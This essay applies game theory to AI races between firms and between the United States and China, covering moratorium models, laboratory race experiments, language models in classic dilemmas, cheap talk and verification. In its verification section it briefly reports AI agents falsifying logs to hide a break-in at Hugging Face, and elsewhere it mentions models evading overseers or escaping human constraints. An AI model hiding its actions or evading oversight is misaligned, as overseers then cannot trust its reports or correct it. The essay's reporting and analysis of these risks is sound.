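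In the example, better detection destroys and then restores cooperation only if trust is between about 7% and 12%. With more trust than that, the firms can always cooperate in one way or the other, and faster detection eventually rules out the equilibrium in which both certainly race. When trust is below 4.7%, racing is the only outcome however fast detection is, because a firm that stops is too unlikely to have a rational rival that will notice. The result is better read as a warning about agreements to stop simultaneously than as a case against verification. Such an agreement is vulnerable because each side wants to see the other stop first, and good monitoring makes it easier to act on that wish.

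An arrangement could in principle avoid the problem by detecting violations as well as it detects stops and penalizing violations. The model has no such penalty. The only downside for a firm that keeps racing after the agreed date is the extra danger, because its rival has stopped for good and cannot retaliate. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, where slowing down is reversible, a shorter lag only helps. *Racing to Ruin* briefly discusses restarts. A threat to resume development could support an early joint stop, but it could also sustain a race beyond the upper limit, since the backward argument relies on a stop being permanent.

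Whether a state's decision to stop would be permanent depends on what it gives up. A government that halts large training runs for a year keeps its chips and researchers, so the pacing model describes its position better than the trust model does. One that dismantles its data centres, or lets its best people leave for other work, is closer to the firms in the trust model. Together, the models suggest that negotiators should seek steps that each side can reverse, at least until there is enough trust for permanent ones. However, a reversible step proves less about the side that takes it.

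### From firms to states

Firms in this model care only about profit, and their worst outcome is earning nothing. Being left behind is never worse than disaster, and a firm that stops alone still has a small positive payoff. A state might rank these outcomes differently. If it valued being left behind by a rival that never stops at −2 instead of 0.74, and the other payoffs in the table stayed the same, the trust it needed to choose an agreed date over waiting for confirmation would rise from 9% to 41%. A government might also value avoiding a catastrophe much more than a firm does, which would bring the required trust back down. We cannot tell from the model which of these differences is larger.

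The firms are also evenly matched, and only the more advanced one creates danger. If a second developer near the frontier added to the risk, a firm that stopped would make the race a little safer for the firm still racing. Fudenberg and Koh conjecture that this could encourage that firm to race longer, which would weaken the argument that a visible stop leads the rival to stop too.

The model also simplifies by assuming that each firm knows how much its rival distrusts it. Each firm keeps its own type secret, but both start from the same probability p, apply it to each other, and know this. When p is 12%, each firm can work out that a rational rival would be willing to keep to an agreed date. The only thing left to judge is whether the rival expects the date to hold. Two governments would rarely be in this position, since each would have its own intelligence about the other and would have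 to guess what the other had concluded. The thresholds of 9% and 17% therefore describe how much trust is enough when the level of trust is common knowledge, and a different model is needed when the doubts are private.

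## What players do in experiments when both outcomes are stable

A model can show that joint racing and joint restraint are both stable, and how much trust is needed for restraint, but it usually cannot show which would occur. Experimenters have studied which outcome people reach by paying them to play games with more than one equilibrium. Most of these experiments are decades old and do not involve AI, but one from July 2026 used a game about a race to develop a technology.

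### A race between two companies

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online and matched in pairs. Each person played a company and chose in every round between "safe" development (restraint), which moved the company forward one step, and "unsafe" development (racing), which moved it forward 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, and nine rounds on average.

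Racing also paid more in each round. Each company earned 1 point if both held back and 2 if both raced. If only one raced, it earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6. These amounts were small compared with the final prize of 100 points (£2), which went to the company that was ahead at the end or was split if the two were level.

Only the winner could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had raced. A winner who had raced in every round faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90%, and one who had raced in half the rounds faced half of that. The experimenters varied only the maximum risk.

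Fernández Domingos and Han work out which outcomes would be stable if each player had to choose one pace for the whole race. Two players who always hold back get 59 points each, which is half the prize plus one point for each of nine rounds. If one player always races and the other always holds back, the one who races gets 121.6 points if there is no setback. Joint racing is the only equilibrium when the maximum risk is below about 51.5%. Joint racing and joint restraint are both stable from there up to about 92.1%, and only joint restraint is stable above that. The table gives the average payoffs in the notation used for the earlier games, the critical beliefs that follow from them, and how often people raced from the second round on.

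| Maximum risk | R | T | P | S | Stable outcomes | Critical belief | Choices to race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | joint racing | none (racing is dominant) | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | both | 68% | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | both | 3% | 56% |

Two of the three groups were therefore in the range with two stable outcomes, and none was in the range where only restraint is stable. (At 10%, joint racing pays slightly more than joint restraint, so that game was not even a prisoner's dilemma.)

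People raced most often where racing was the only stable outcome. But the experimenters added the 10% group later, and 69% of that group were from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. When the analysis controls for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

The comparison between 60% and 90% is more informative because risk dominance predicts racing at 60% and restraint at 90%. For restraint to be the better choice, a player needed to be 68% confident in the other's restraint at 60%, but only 3% confident at 90%. People nevertheless raced equally often at both levels. At 90%, a winner who had raced in 56% of rounds had about an even chance of losing everything.

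One possible explanation is that players could change pace in every round, and someone who always holds back is easy to beat. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, a rival that races once and then holds back wins by half a step with only a 10% risk of a setback, and can expect about 99 points instead of 59. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore add two rules that copy the rival's last move, one starting with restraint and the other with racing. With all four rules available, always holding back is never an equilibrium. When the maximum risk is 10% or 60%, the players race in equilibrium. When it is 90%, the only equilibrium is for both to start with restraint and copy each other, so neither ever races.

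This richer analysis also predicts a large change between 60% and 90%, but none occurred. Fernández Domingos and Han simulate how the four rules would spread through a population and come close to the observed rates, but only with settings under which payoffs hardly affect which rule players adopt. Under those settings, a player who compares its own rule with one that earns 50 points more switches to it 62% of the time, compared with 50% if it chose at random.

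An average of 56% could mean that every pair mixed the two paces, or that some pairs mostly raced while others mostly held back, as one might expect with two stable outcomes. There is some evidence for both. In pairs where the winner raced a lot, the loser tended to race a lot too, especially when the risk was high. An analysis that allows for such differences between pairs suggests that players who had just raced were less likely to race in the next round. Alternating is a sensible way to stay ahead at a lower risk.

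### Did falling behind make people race?

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: that people would race less at 90% than at 60%, and that people's attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, would affect how often they raced. The data supported neither, so the paper's main findings come from patterns the researchers looked for afterwards.

The clearest result is that players responded to each other. Among players who had just held back, the odds of racing next were 1.9 times as high when the rival had just raced as when it had not. In the analysis that allows for differences between pairs, the ratio falls to 1.3, which could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both players were inclined to race from the start.

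The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had held back, each further step behind raised the odds of racing by about a third in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048). In another version, which omits the player's first-round choice, the effect could be due to chance (p = 0.113). After a round in which only the rival had raced, which is how a player falls behind, position had almost no estimated effect. Players who had just raced were, if anything, more likely to race again when they were ahead.

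The experiment therefore gives only slight support to the moratorium model's prediction that a laggard will race against a leader that pauses. It also didn't test that prediction directly, since all players started in equal positions and any gap came from their own choices.

### Why large groups slide to the worst outcome

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) provides the best-known evidence on which equilibrium people reach. Students at Texas A&M University each picked a number from 1 to 7, without talking. Each earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number picked in the group, minus 10 cents times their own number. Each player earned $1.30 if everyone picked 7, and 70 cents if everyone picked 1. Someone who picked 7 when another player picked 1 earned 10 cents.

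The game has seven equilibria, one for each number that all players could pick together, and everyone prefers the one at 7. Picking a high number is like restraint because it benefits a player only if nobody else picks a lower one. Similarly, in the RAND model, a single racer is enough to cause the full danger.

Crawford (1991) reports in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* that first choices varied widely in groups of 14 to 16 people, but within ten rounds 72% of players were picking 1. The experimenters then removed the cost of picking a high number, and by the fifth round 96% picked 7. When they restored the cost, 84% picked 1 within another five rounds. The players evidently understood the game, and having just reached the best outcome together did not help them stay there.

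Pairs did much better with the same payoffs. When the same two people played together throughout, 90% of players reached 7 within seven rounds. Choices showed no clear trend when partners changed every round.

A simplified version of the game, in which players can pick only 7 or 1, shows why group size matters so much. A player should pick 7 if there is at least a 50% chance that nobody else picks 1. That requires being 50% confident that a single partner will pick 7, but 95% confident in each of 14 others if they decide independently.

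*When and Why?* (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006), a survey of coordination failure in the laboratory, lists several other experiments that used the same payoffs with groups of 6 to 14 and produced the same slide. Di Girolamo (2015) found that groups of three coordinated better than groups of six.

The fixed pairs are the closer comparison for a race between the United States and China, while the large groups are closer if any of several states or companies could create the danger alone. In an experiment by Weber, which Devetag and Ortmann describe, groups that started small and grew slowly could keep a good outcome, provided that each new member knew the group's history. This gives some support for starting with an agreement between two states and adding others later.

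However, the pairs could learn by trial and error, because a player who picked 7 too soon earned only 60 cents less than by playing safe and could try again in the next round. A state that held back too soon might not get another chance.

### Messages and lasting partners

Unlike governments, players in these experiments could not talk to each other. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992) tested non-binding messages in *Communication in Coordination Games*. In one of their games, two players each earned 1,000 if both chose the cooperative option, and a player who chose it alone earned nothing. The safe option paid 800 whatever the other player did, so the critical belief is 80%.

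Devetag and Ortmann report that failure to reach the better outcome was widespread when neither player could send a message and still significant when only one could. Cooper and colleagues report that players always reached it when both could send messages. One-way messages are likely less effective because the receiver learns what the sender plans, but the sender doesn't learn whether the receiver believes it. When the critical belief is 80%, that doubt can be enough to make the sender play safe.

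Messages helped players coordinate less reliably in the other type of game that Cooper and colleagues studied, which included an extra, cooperative strategy. One-way messages made the better equilibrium more common, but two-way messages did not always reduce coordination failures.

Messages also help large groups. Blume and Ortmann (2007), in *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, ran the game with numbers from 1 to 7 in 12 groups of nine people. Four groups played without messages and got results like those of the original experiment. In the other eight, all players announced a number before each round and saw how many people had announced each number. The announcements helped groups reach the best outcome.

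In the game with payoffs of 1,000 and 800, a player who intends to play safe gains nothing by persuading the other to cooperate. A state that intends to race, however, usually gains if its rival holds back (T is larger than P), so it has a reason to promise restraint whatever it plans. Clark, Kay and Sefton tested a game of this kind, in which playing safe earned 900 against a cooperator and 700 against another safe player. Devetag and Ortmann report that messages were less effective there. The success of two-way messages in the simpler game therefore probably overstates how well talks between rivals would work.

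Expecting to meet again can make players more likely to cooperate from the start. In an experiment by Clark and Sefton, also described in the survey, 60% of players who knew they would keep the same partner chose the risky cooperative option in the first round, compared with 30% of those whose partners would change.

Devetag and Ortmann conclude that coordination failure is likely to be the exception, both in and outside the laboratory. Some of the strongest evidence comes from an experiment by Rankin, van Huyck and Battalio, in which groups of eight played 75 two-person stag hunts in changing pairs. The critical belief changed from game to game. By the last ten games, about 90% of choices were cooperative, even when the critical belief was above one half and racing would be risk-dominant. In *Comparing Models of Strategic Thinking* (2008), Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Iriberri likewise found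 that the equilibrium with the highest payoffs predicted first choices in van Huyck and colleagues' games better than the risk-dominant one.

These results are evidence against the view that people generally choose the less risky equilibrium. They do not show that the better outcome will last, because players in the large groups also chose many fairly high numbers at first and then dropped to the lowest.

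### AI models in the same dilemmas

Cobben and colleagues gave 15 language models 1,535 written scenarios, each matching one of six standard games. Each model played against itself, and in the main test it read a story without numerical payoffs. The table shows how often the models chose what was best for both sides taken together.

| Game | Best joint result |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 47% |
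| Stag hunt | 57% |
| Chicken | 77% |
| Battle of the sexes (both want to match, but each prefers a different option) | 47% |
| Pure coordination | 80% |
| No conflict | 100% |

The small difference between the first two games is surprising, since only the stag hunt can give a self-interested player a reason for restraint. Some models did cooperate much more in the stag hunt, such as Gemini 3 Flash, which cooperated in 18% of cases in the prisoner's dilemma and 85% in the stag hunt. Others cooperated less in the stag hunt than in the prisoner's dilemma. Claude 4.5 Opus went from 98% in the prisoner's dilemma to 70% in the stag hunt, and GPT-5.2 from 59% to 31%. One possible reason is that the uncooperative option in a stag hunt is also the cautious one, so a model trained to avoid harm might choose it.

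How Cobben and colleagues presented the games strongly affected the models' choices. When they removed the story from the prisoner's dilemmas and left only the payoffs, the models chose the equilibrium, mutual defection, about 91% of the time. So a model's restraint in a story about autonomous weapons may be weak evidence of what it would do with a table of payoffs.

Cobben and colleagues also tested six models with prompts that included institutions that might help. A trusted mediator who privately recommended a choice to each side raised the share of best joint results across all games from 62% to about 93%. Messages could make results worse in chicken, because a promise of restraint, which is reassuring in a stag hunt, gives the other side a reason to race. Models that learned that the other side would give way often refused to give way themselves, and the share of chicken games ending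 in a crash rose from 6% to 26%.

### How far the results apply to governments

People in these experiments did not consistently reach either the good or the bad equilibrium. Pairs that stayed together across rounds, or who could both send messages in a simple stag hunt, usually reached the better outcome. Large groups that could not talk usually reached the worst one. In the only one of these games designed as a technology race, people chose to race a little over half the time, even when joint restraint would have paid them far more.

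The race experiment is the closest to the AI race in subject, but a disaster in it harmed only the winner, whereas in most of the models a disaster harms both states. Players could therefore avoid the danger by deliberately staying slightly behind, but a state cannot protect itself from an uncontrolled superintelligence that way. If the danger had been shared, players would have had more reason to care about their rival's pace, but it is not obvious whether they would have raced more or less.

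After every round, players in the experiment saw exactly what their rival had done, how far it had advanced and how much risk it had taken on. Governments have less information, since a rival state might hide its progress for months. But the players could not talk, sign an agreement or penalize a breach, so the experiment cannot show whether talks would have reduced racing. Fernández Domingos and Han list monitoring, commitments and coordinated slowdowns among the things to test next.

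The players also had little money at stake. The total bonus in the race experiment was at most £5, and students in the game with seven numbers could earn between about $6 and $35 in a typical two-hour session. Larger stakes might make officials more careful, or more afraid of being the only one to hold back. Each player decided alone, whereas governments decide through advisers, ministries and elected leaders. Devetag and Ortmann acknowledge that researchers in this field have paid little attention to whether their results hold outside the laboratory.

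AI models are poor substitutes for governments because their choices changed so much with the wording of the problem. The results are more useful as a warning to officials who might ask such a model for advice. Two of the 15 models were no longer available when Cobben and colleagues repeated some of their tests, so a government would probably be using a model that was not among those tested.

In the race experiment and the classic games, the players also knew each other's payoffs, so they knew whether the other would gain from joint restraint, even if they were unsure what the other would do. A government may be unsure about both its rival's payoffs and its rival's actions.

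## Private doubts about intentions and what talks can repair

In the trust model, each firm knows exactly how much its rival distrusts it, and a rival is either willing to stop or never will be. But governments differ by degrees in how much they want to race, and they cannot observe this in each other. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows that an arms race can then be the only equilibrium, even when nearly every state would prefer joint restraint, and that talks can sometimes prevent the race even though nobody enforces what the states say.

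### How a small doubt spreads

Two states choose at the same time whether to build new weapons (racing) or hold back (restraint). If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 0. A state that holds back while its rival races loses d. A state that races always loses c, but it also gains μ from being ahead if its rival holds back.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | R = 0 | S = −d |
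| **State races** | T = μ − c | P = −c |

A state's type is its own c, which covers everything that makes racing unattractive to it, including money, other priorities and, for AI, fear of an accident. Each state knows its own c but knows only how likely each value is for its rival. Since d is larger than any possible c, every state would rather race than be left behind. Racing is dominant for a state whose c is below μ. Any other state has stag hunt preferences, with a critical belief of (d − c)/(d − μ).

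Suppose d is 10, μ is 0.4, and c is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 8. Then 5% of states have a c below 0.4 and race whatever their rivals do, while the other 95% like joint restraint best. A state with a c of 0.8 prefers joint restraint, but it will hold back only if it is at least 96% sure that its rival will too. It can be at most 95% sure, because 5% of rivals always race. It therefore races, as does every other state with a c below 0.88, which brings the share of states that race to 11%.

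Every state must now assume at least an 11% chance that its rival will race. That makes states with a c of up to 1.46 race, which is 18% of all states. Repeating this reasoning raises the share to 27%, 37%, 50%, 65% and 82%. The most reluctant state, with a c of 8, would hold back if it saw at least a 21% chance that its rival would too, but that chance is now at most about 18%, so it also races. All of this happens in the states' reasoning, before any of them has built anything. If μ were so small that only one state in a thousand always raced, the chain would take 24 steps instead of eight, and every state would still race.

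Baliga and Sjöström call the requirement for this the multiplier condition:

F(c) × d ≥ c, for every possible c

F(c) is the share of states whose cost is c or lower. The condition means that a state of any type would race if it expected all states with lower costs to race, so the chain never stops. In the example, F(c) is c/8, and the condition holds because 10c/8 is always at least c. When the condition holds, the only equilibrium is for every state to race, however small μ is. When it fails and μ is small enough, there is also an equilibrium in which some states hold back.

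The condition fails when states with fairly low costs are rare. Suppose 5% of states always race, as before, but all the others have a c between 4 and 8. A state with a c of 4 would race only if it thought its rival was at least 37.5% likely to race. It faces a 5% chance, so it can hold back, and so can every state with a higher c. An earlier model, published by the political scientist Andrew Kydd in 1997, had only "greedy" states and "security seekers". Baliga and Sjöström point out that fear cannot spread this way in Kydd's model, because security seekers have no reason to arm if greedy states are rare enough. A government that wants to rule out a spiral therefore needs to know that its rival prefers joint restraint and roughly how strong that preference is.

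Fear also spreads less easily if being left behind is not so terrible. In the RAND model, a country that holds back against a racing rival loses only m, and a country that thinks racing is very dangerous would gain far more than that if both held back. Suppose m is 2 and each country's private estimate of the danger, c, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20. Then 10% of countries race whatever they expect their rival to do, and fear of a racing rival raises the share only to about 11%. Fear leads every country to race only if more than a quarter would race regardless. With Baliga and Sjöström's payoffs, a tiny doubt can be enough, because even the most reluctant state would rather race than be left behind. How closely AI resembles their case depends on how much states fear defeat.

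The chain also requires each side to have doubts about the other. If everyone knew that B's cost was above 0.88 in the first example, B could safely hold back despite a 5% chance that A always races. Knowing this, A could also hold back, unless it was the type that always races. Joint racing would still be an equilibrium, but no longer the only one.

### What talks can change

Theorists call a message cheap talk if sending it carries no penalty and it binds nobody. A treaty without an enforcer is cheap talk. It might not help here, since every state wants its rival to hold back and would say whatever brings that about. Baliga and Sjöström prove that an arms race is still certain under the natural arrangement, in which tougher states announce that they are hawks and milder ones announce that they are doves.

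They find that another arrangement works, in which the toughest states say the same things as the mildest. In the example where 5% of states always race, their equations give three groups.

| Group | Share of states | Message | Races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough (c below about 1.5) | 19% | dove | always |
| Fairly tough (c from about 1.5 to 2.9) | 17% | hawk | unless the rival also says hawk |
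| Normal (c above about 2.9) | 64% | dove | only if the rival says hawk |

A state that says "dove" has a 64% chance of meeting a rival that holds back, compared with 17% if it says "hawk". Very tough states say "dove" to get ahead of a rival that trusts them. Normal states say it because a hawkish message would draw them into races they do not want. A fairly tough state cares most about matching its rival. It finds racing against everyone too expensive and trusting a possibly false dove too risky, so it says "hawk", after which it at least knows what the rival will do.

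When two states have both said "dove", each can be 77% confident that the other will show restraint. Even the normal state that needs the most reassurance requires only 74%, so normal states hold back. The talks have separated out the fairly tough states, whose presence among the others let the fear spread, but they have not exposed the very tough ones.

Without talks, both states race in every case. The next table gives the results with talks, calculated from the same equations, as the share of states that would always race falls, and μ with it.

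| States that always race | Both hold back | One races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 44% | 24% | 32% |
| 1% | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 86% | 10% | 4% |

Baliga and Sjöström prove that the risk of a race approaches zero as the states that always race disappear, but in this example the risk falls slowly. Even when only one state in a thousand always races, at least one side races in about 14% of cases, because many very tough states would hold back if they were sure their rival would too. In any equilibrium where talks achieve something, a state that always races will also sometimes deceive and exploit a peaceful one, since it has no reason to reveal itself.

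Talks can also fail completely, because there is always an equilibrium in which both sides ignore the messages. For talks to help, both sides must interpret the messages in the same unusual way, taking harsh words as a sign that the sender is open to a deal with a state that speaks just as harshly.

Baliga and Sjöström find historical parallels for each kind of behavior. Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for 1913 to avoid a battleship race, and Germany responded as a hawk. In 1935 Hitler's government signed an accord limiting its fleet to 35% of Britain's, without intending to keep it. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded arms control agreements with it. These cases illustrate the strategies, but they are weak evidence for the model because someone who already knows the outcome can usually find a label that fits.

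### Would a state planning to race say the same?

A state that intends to race usually gains if its rival holds back, so it has as much reason to promise restraint as a state that intends to keep its promise. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded in 1990 that in a stag hunt of this kind, the rival learns nothing from such a promise and should not change its mind because of it.

According to Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, accept Aumann's logic but suspect that talk will lead to the better outcome anyway. The earlier stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0 gives some support for this view. A state that promises restraint and is believed gets 4 by keeping its word and 3 by breaking it, so it does better to keep a promise that is believed. Aumann's objection is that the promise itself gives the other state no reason to believe it.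 Laboratory results give some support to both views, since messages helped players reach the better outcome but worked less well when a player who meant to play safe could gain by lying.

Baliga and Sjöström answer that states want different things from talks. If every state cared only about disarming its rival, Aumann would be right and they would all say "dove". Their equilibrium works because some states care more about avoiding a mismatch. It also depends on a stag hunt being likely. If both governments are known to prefer racing alone to joint restraint, talks change nothing.

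### Gestures that a racer would not make

Kydd's account of reassurance starts from the premise that words are weak evidence of a state's intentions. A state that wants to cooperate can show this through a gesture that sacrifices so much that a state planning to exploit its rival would not make it.

A reassuring gesture has to lower the payoff more for a state that later races than for one that holds back, and a large loss for both is not enough. Suppose A's rival will hold back if A reassures it and will race otherwise. If A has the stag-hunt payoffs, reassuring the rival raises A's payoff from 2 to 4. If A has a temptation payoff of 5, it can reassure the rival and then race, which raises its payoff from 2 to 5. A gesture that lowers the payoff by 2.5 in both cases is therefore worthwhile only for the state that plans to race. Handing over chips needed for a race might lower the payoff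 by 1 for a state that meant to hold back and by 4 for one that meant to race, and only the first would then make the gesture.

A small sacrifice is weak evidence of a state's intentions, but a large one could leave the state exposed if its rival turns out to be hostile. The state can reduce this danger by starting with sacrifices it could survive, although a deceptive rival that is willing to wait may match the early ones.

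### The US-China dialogue

Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes a 2024 meeting between the two countries in Switzerland, at which the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then US national security adviser, says that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". This suspicion matches Aumann's objection, since the United States would also propose limits if it only wanted to stay ahead. The two sides still agreed later that year to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

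The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing. This changed in the spring of 2026, according to the same article, when the ability of Anthropic's model Mythos to break into computer systems alarmed both governments. Negotiators held the first session of a new AI dialogue in September, during a round of trade talks in the United States, according to China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The United States proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security, as LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026) reports. Days later, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up the dialogue formally, hold another round in November and create a channel for AI incidents.

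聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gives 27 November as the agreed date for the next round and says preparations were under way through the trade negotiations. It is unclear whether that round took place. The known results of November come from the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on the 19th. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the dialogue for the United States, said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contained this. Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what they would be or when negotiations would begin.

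The status of the incident channel is also uncertain. In a Chinese state television report by 陈 (2026), *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？*, Kevin Rudd, president of the Asia Society, said he understood that the channel was already running, but Bessent spoke in November as if the two sides were still establishing it. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asks whether the text defines an "incident" and who is at each end of the channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says each government would first need its own system for making companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

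### What each government says about the danger

Trump's statements about controlling AI have differed, even from one day to the next. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 19 November he told the other Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements", and that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" it, as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). A day later, announcing the joint guardrails, he said the technology "may be too super".

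Bessent's view is more consistent. He wants to work with China on shared risks and says the United States "must stay ahead". In The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026), he describes American laboratories' lead as "our shield" against foreign AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he called Chinese models used in cyberattacks "dangerous" and said the military understanding had nothing to do with competition.

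Xi has repeatedly called for AI to remain under human control. At Shenzhen he asked China and the United States to coordinate against its safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In July he said that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country", which The Daily Jagran interprets as a reference to the United States. Chinese state media are blunter about the United States. The report by 陈 quotes the US defence secretary's promise to win the military AI race and discusses at length an American intelligence report, written with a chatbot's help, that nearly led US forces to board an ordinary merchant ship.

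*What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, a November essay in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. It differs greatly from the Chinese position in 2024. The essay is probably better evidence of the leadership's views than a summit speech, because Qiushi's main readers are party officials, and a leadership that wanted them to race without hesitation would have little reason to frighten them. But it does not show what China would do if the United States slowed down.

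### Cheap talk and costly signals in 2026

Nearly everything the two governments have said about restraint is cheap talk. A state that planned to race could give the same speeches and promise the same undefined guardrails. The understanding on military decisions is hardly more informative about the race. It concerns how armed forces use AI, so a government could honor it fully while developing more capable systems as fast as possible.

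Hawkish statements should be interpreted with the same caution. In Baliga and Sjöström's equilibrium, states that always race use mild language, while harsh language comes from states that would hold back if they could tell what their rival intended. Bessent's insistence on staying ahead therefore does not prove that racing is the dominant strategy for the United States. Nor does it prove the opposite, because he is also speaking to American voters and companies, and no one has agreed on how to interpret his statements.

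Some actions in November did involve a sacrifice. The US chip rule of 16 November costs American suppliers business. It shows that Washington values its lead highly, which means a large m in the RAND model. China threatened countermeasures. It then extended its partial suspension of controls on exports of dual-use goods, including minerals, to the United States until 27 January 2027, according to VietnamPlus' *Trung Quốc kêu gọi Mỹ "duy trì sự phát triển ổn định* (2026). China gave up some leverage for two months when it had a ready excuse to use it. This is modest evidence that China wants to keep the trade truce, but almost no evidence about its intentions on AI, since a state racing hard would also want calm relations with its supplier of chips.

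An act can also have more than one explanation. Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips. An optimist could read this as a sign that China is in no hurry. Bessent thinks China is building its own chip industry instead, which would make the country harder to slow down through outside pressure.

The two sides could send costly signals by using the incident channel. A government gives up little by agreeing to a hotline, but reporting an accident in one of its laboratories would reveal something about its capabilities and failures. Such a report would be particularly damaging to a state hiding a fast programme. Silence would be hard to interpret, however, because it could mean that nothing had happened.

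The channel's main purpose is different, and it faces Aumann's problem again. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, asks how Beijing or Washington would assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way if AI agents broke into sensitive systems. A government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. Baliga and Sjöström similarly point out that cheap talk cannot fix a faulty warning system in Schelling's model of false alarms. The caller would need evidence, such as records of the agents' instructions, but even records can mislead. VOA reports that OpenAI agents falsified logs to hide their break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face.

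Talks can convey more about the technology than about intentions. Bessent expects the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Each side has a motive to exaggerate the danger so that the other slows down, but if an American test shows that a model will evade its overseers, Chinese researchers can run the test on their own models instead of trusting the Americans. Such exchanges could lead a government to see its own racing as more dangerous. In VOA's report, Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University says the most realistic goal for now is a conversation about how each country sees the risks.

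### What verification can show

Verification means checking what a rival does instead of relying on what it says. It can provide assurance even if it reveals nothing about motives. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, suppose that a state which holds back has a 50% chance of catching a racing rival early enough to respond. If it does, both race and get 2. Holding back against a racer is then worth 1 on average instead of 0, and racing against a state that holds back is worth 2.5 instead of 3. The critical belief, which is how confident a state must be that its rival will hold back for holding back to be its own better choice, falls from 67% to 40%. With an 80% chance of timely detection, it falls to 18%.

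Verification can also lead a state with worse intentions to comply. A state whose temptation payoff is 5 would break an unmonitored agreement. If being caught in time leaves it with 2, it does better by complying once the chance of detection exceeds one third, provided it expects its rival to comply. The rival then would not need to know which kind of state it was facing.

The effect on Baliga and Sjöström's chain is larger. Suppose again that costs are spread evenly from 0 to 8, and that a state has a 50% chance of spotting a racing rival soon enough to arm and avoid the loss of 10. The chain then stops when about 7% of states race, instead of spreading to all of them. In this example, the chance of timely detection must be at least about 35% for the chain to stop. Imperfect inspection can therefore prevent a spiral, but very weak inspection may have no effect.

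These calculations assume that inspectors can recognize racing. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the one specific understanding reached in Shenzhen. It also reports that they still have to decide which operations count as "major" and how much human participation is enough. An officer who approves whatever a machine recommends would satisfy a loose version of the rule, and an outsider could hardly distinguish this from real human control. A limit on large training runs would at least give inspectors chips, buildings and electricity use to check, though better algorithms could let a state advance within it.

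Even if a government knows exactly what its rival is doing now, it can't be sure what the rival will do later. A full count of German ships after the 1935 naval accord could have shown whether Germany was within its limit, but not that Hitler meant to abandon the limit later. A government that sees its rival holding back still has to judge whether the rival prefers restraint, fears being caught or is waiting for a better moment. The rival's motive matters most when a state is considering steps it could not reverse.

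A government's willingness to accept inspection is better evidence of its intentions than what inspectors find on any one day. Any state that opens a laboratory to foreigners gives up some secrets, but a state with a hidden programme loses far more, and Kydd's kind of signal requires that difference. Neither government has offered such access, and without it officials in Beijing could not have confirmed even OpenAI's pause in training in September.

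One government could open itself first without waiting for the other, because the spiral in Baliga and Sjöström's model needs doubt on both sides. It would still risk facing one of the few rivals that always race, and that risk would be worth taking only if its own reluctance to race were strong enough.

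## Choosing an outcome without knowing the rival's beliefs

Inspectors can tell a government what its rival is doing now, but not what the rival expects. Game theorists have proposed several ways for players to settle on one of two stable outcomes without knowing each other's expectations. Each proposal relies on another assumption instead, and some of these assumptions fit two rival governments better than others.

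### How noisy estimates can select one outcome

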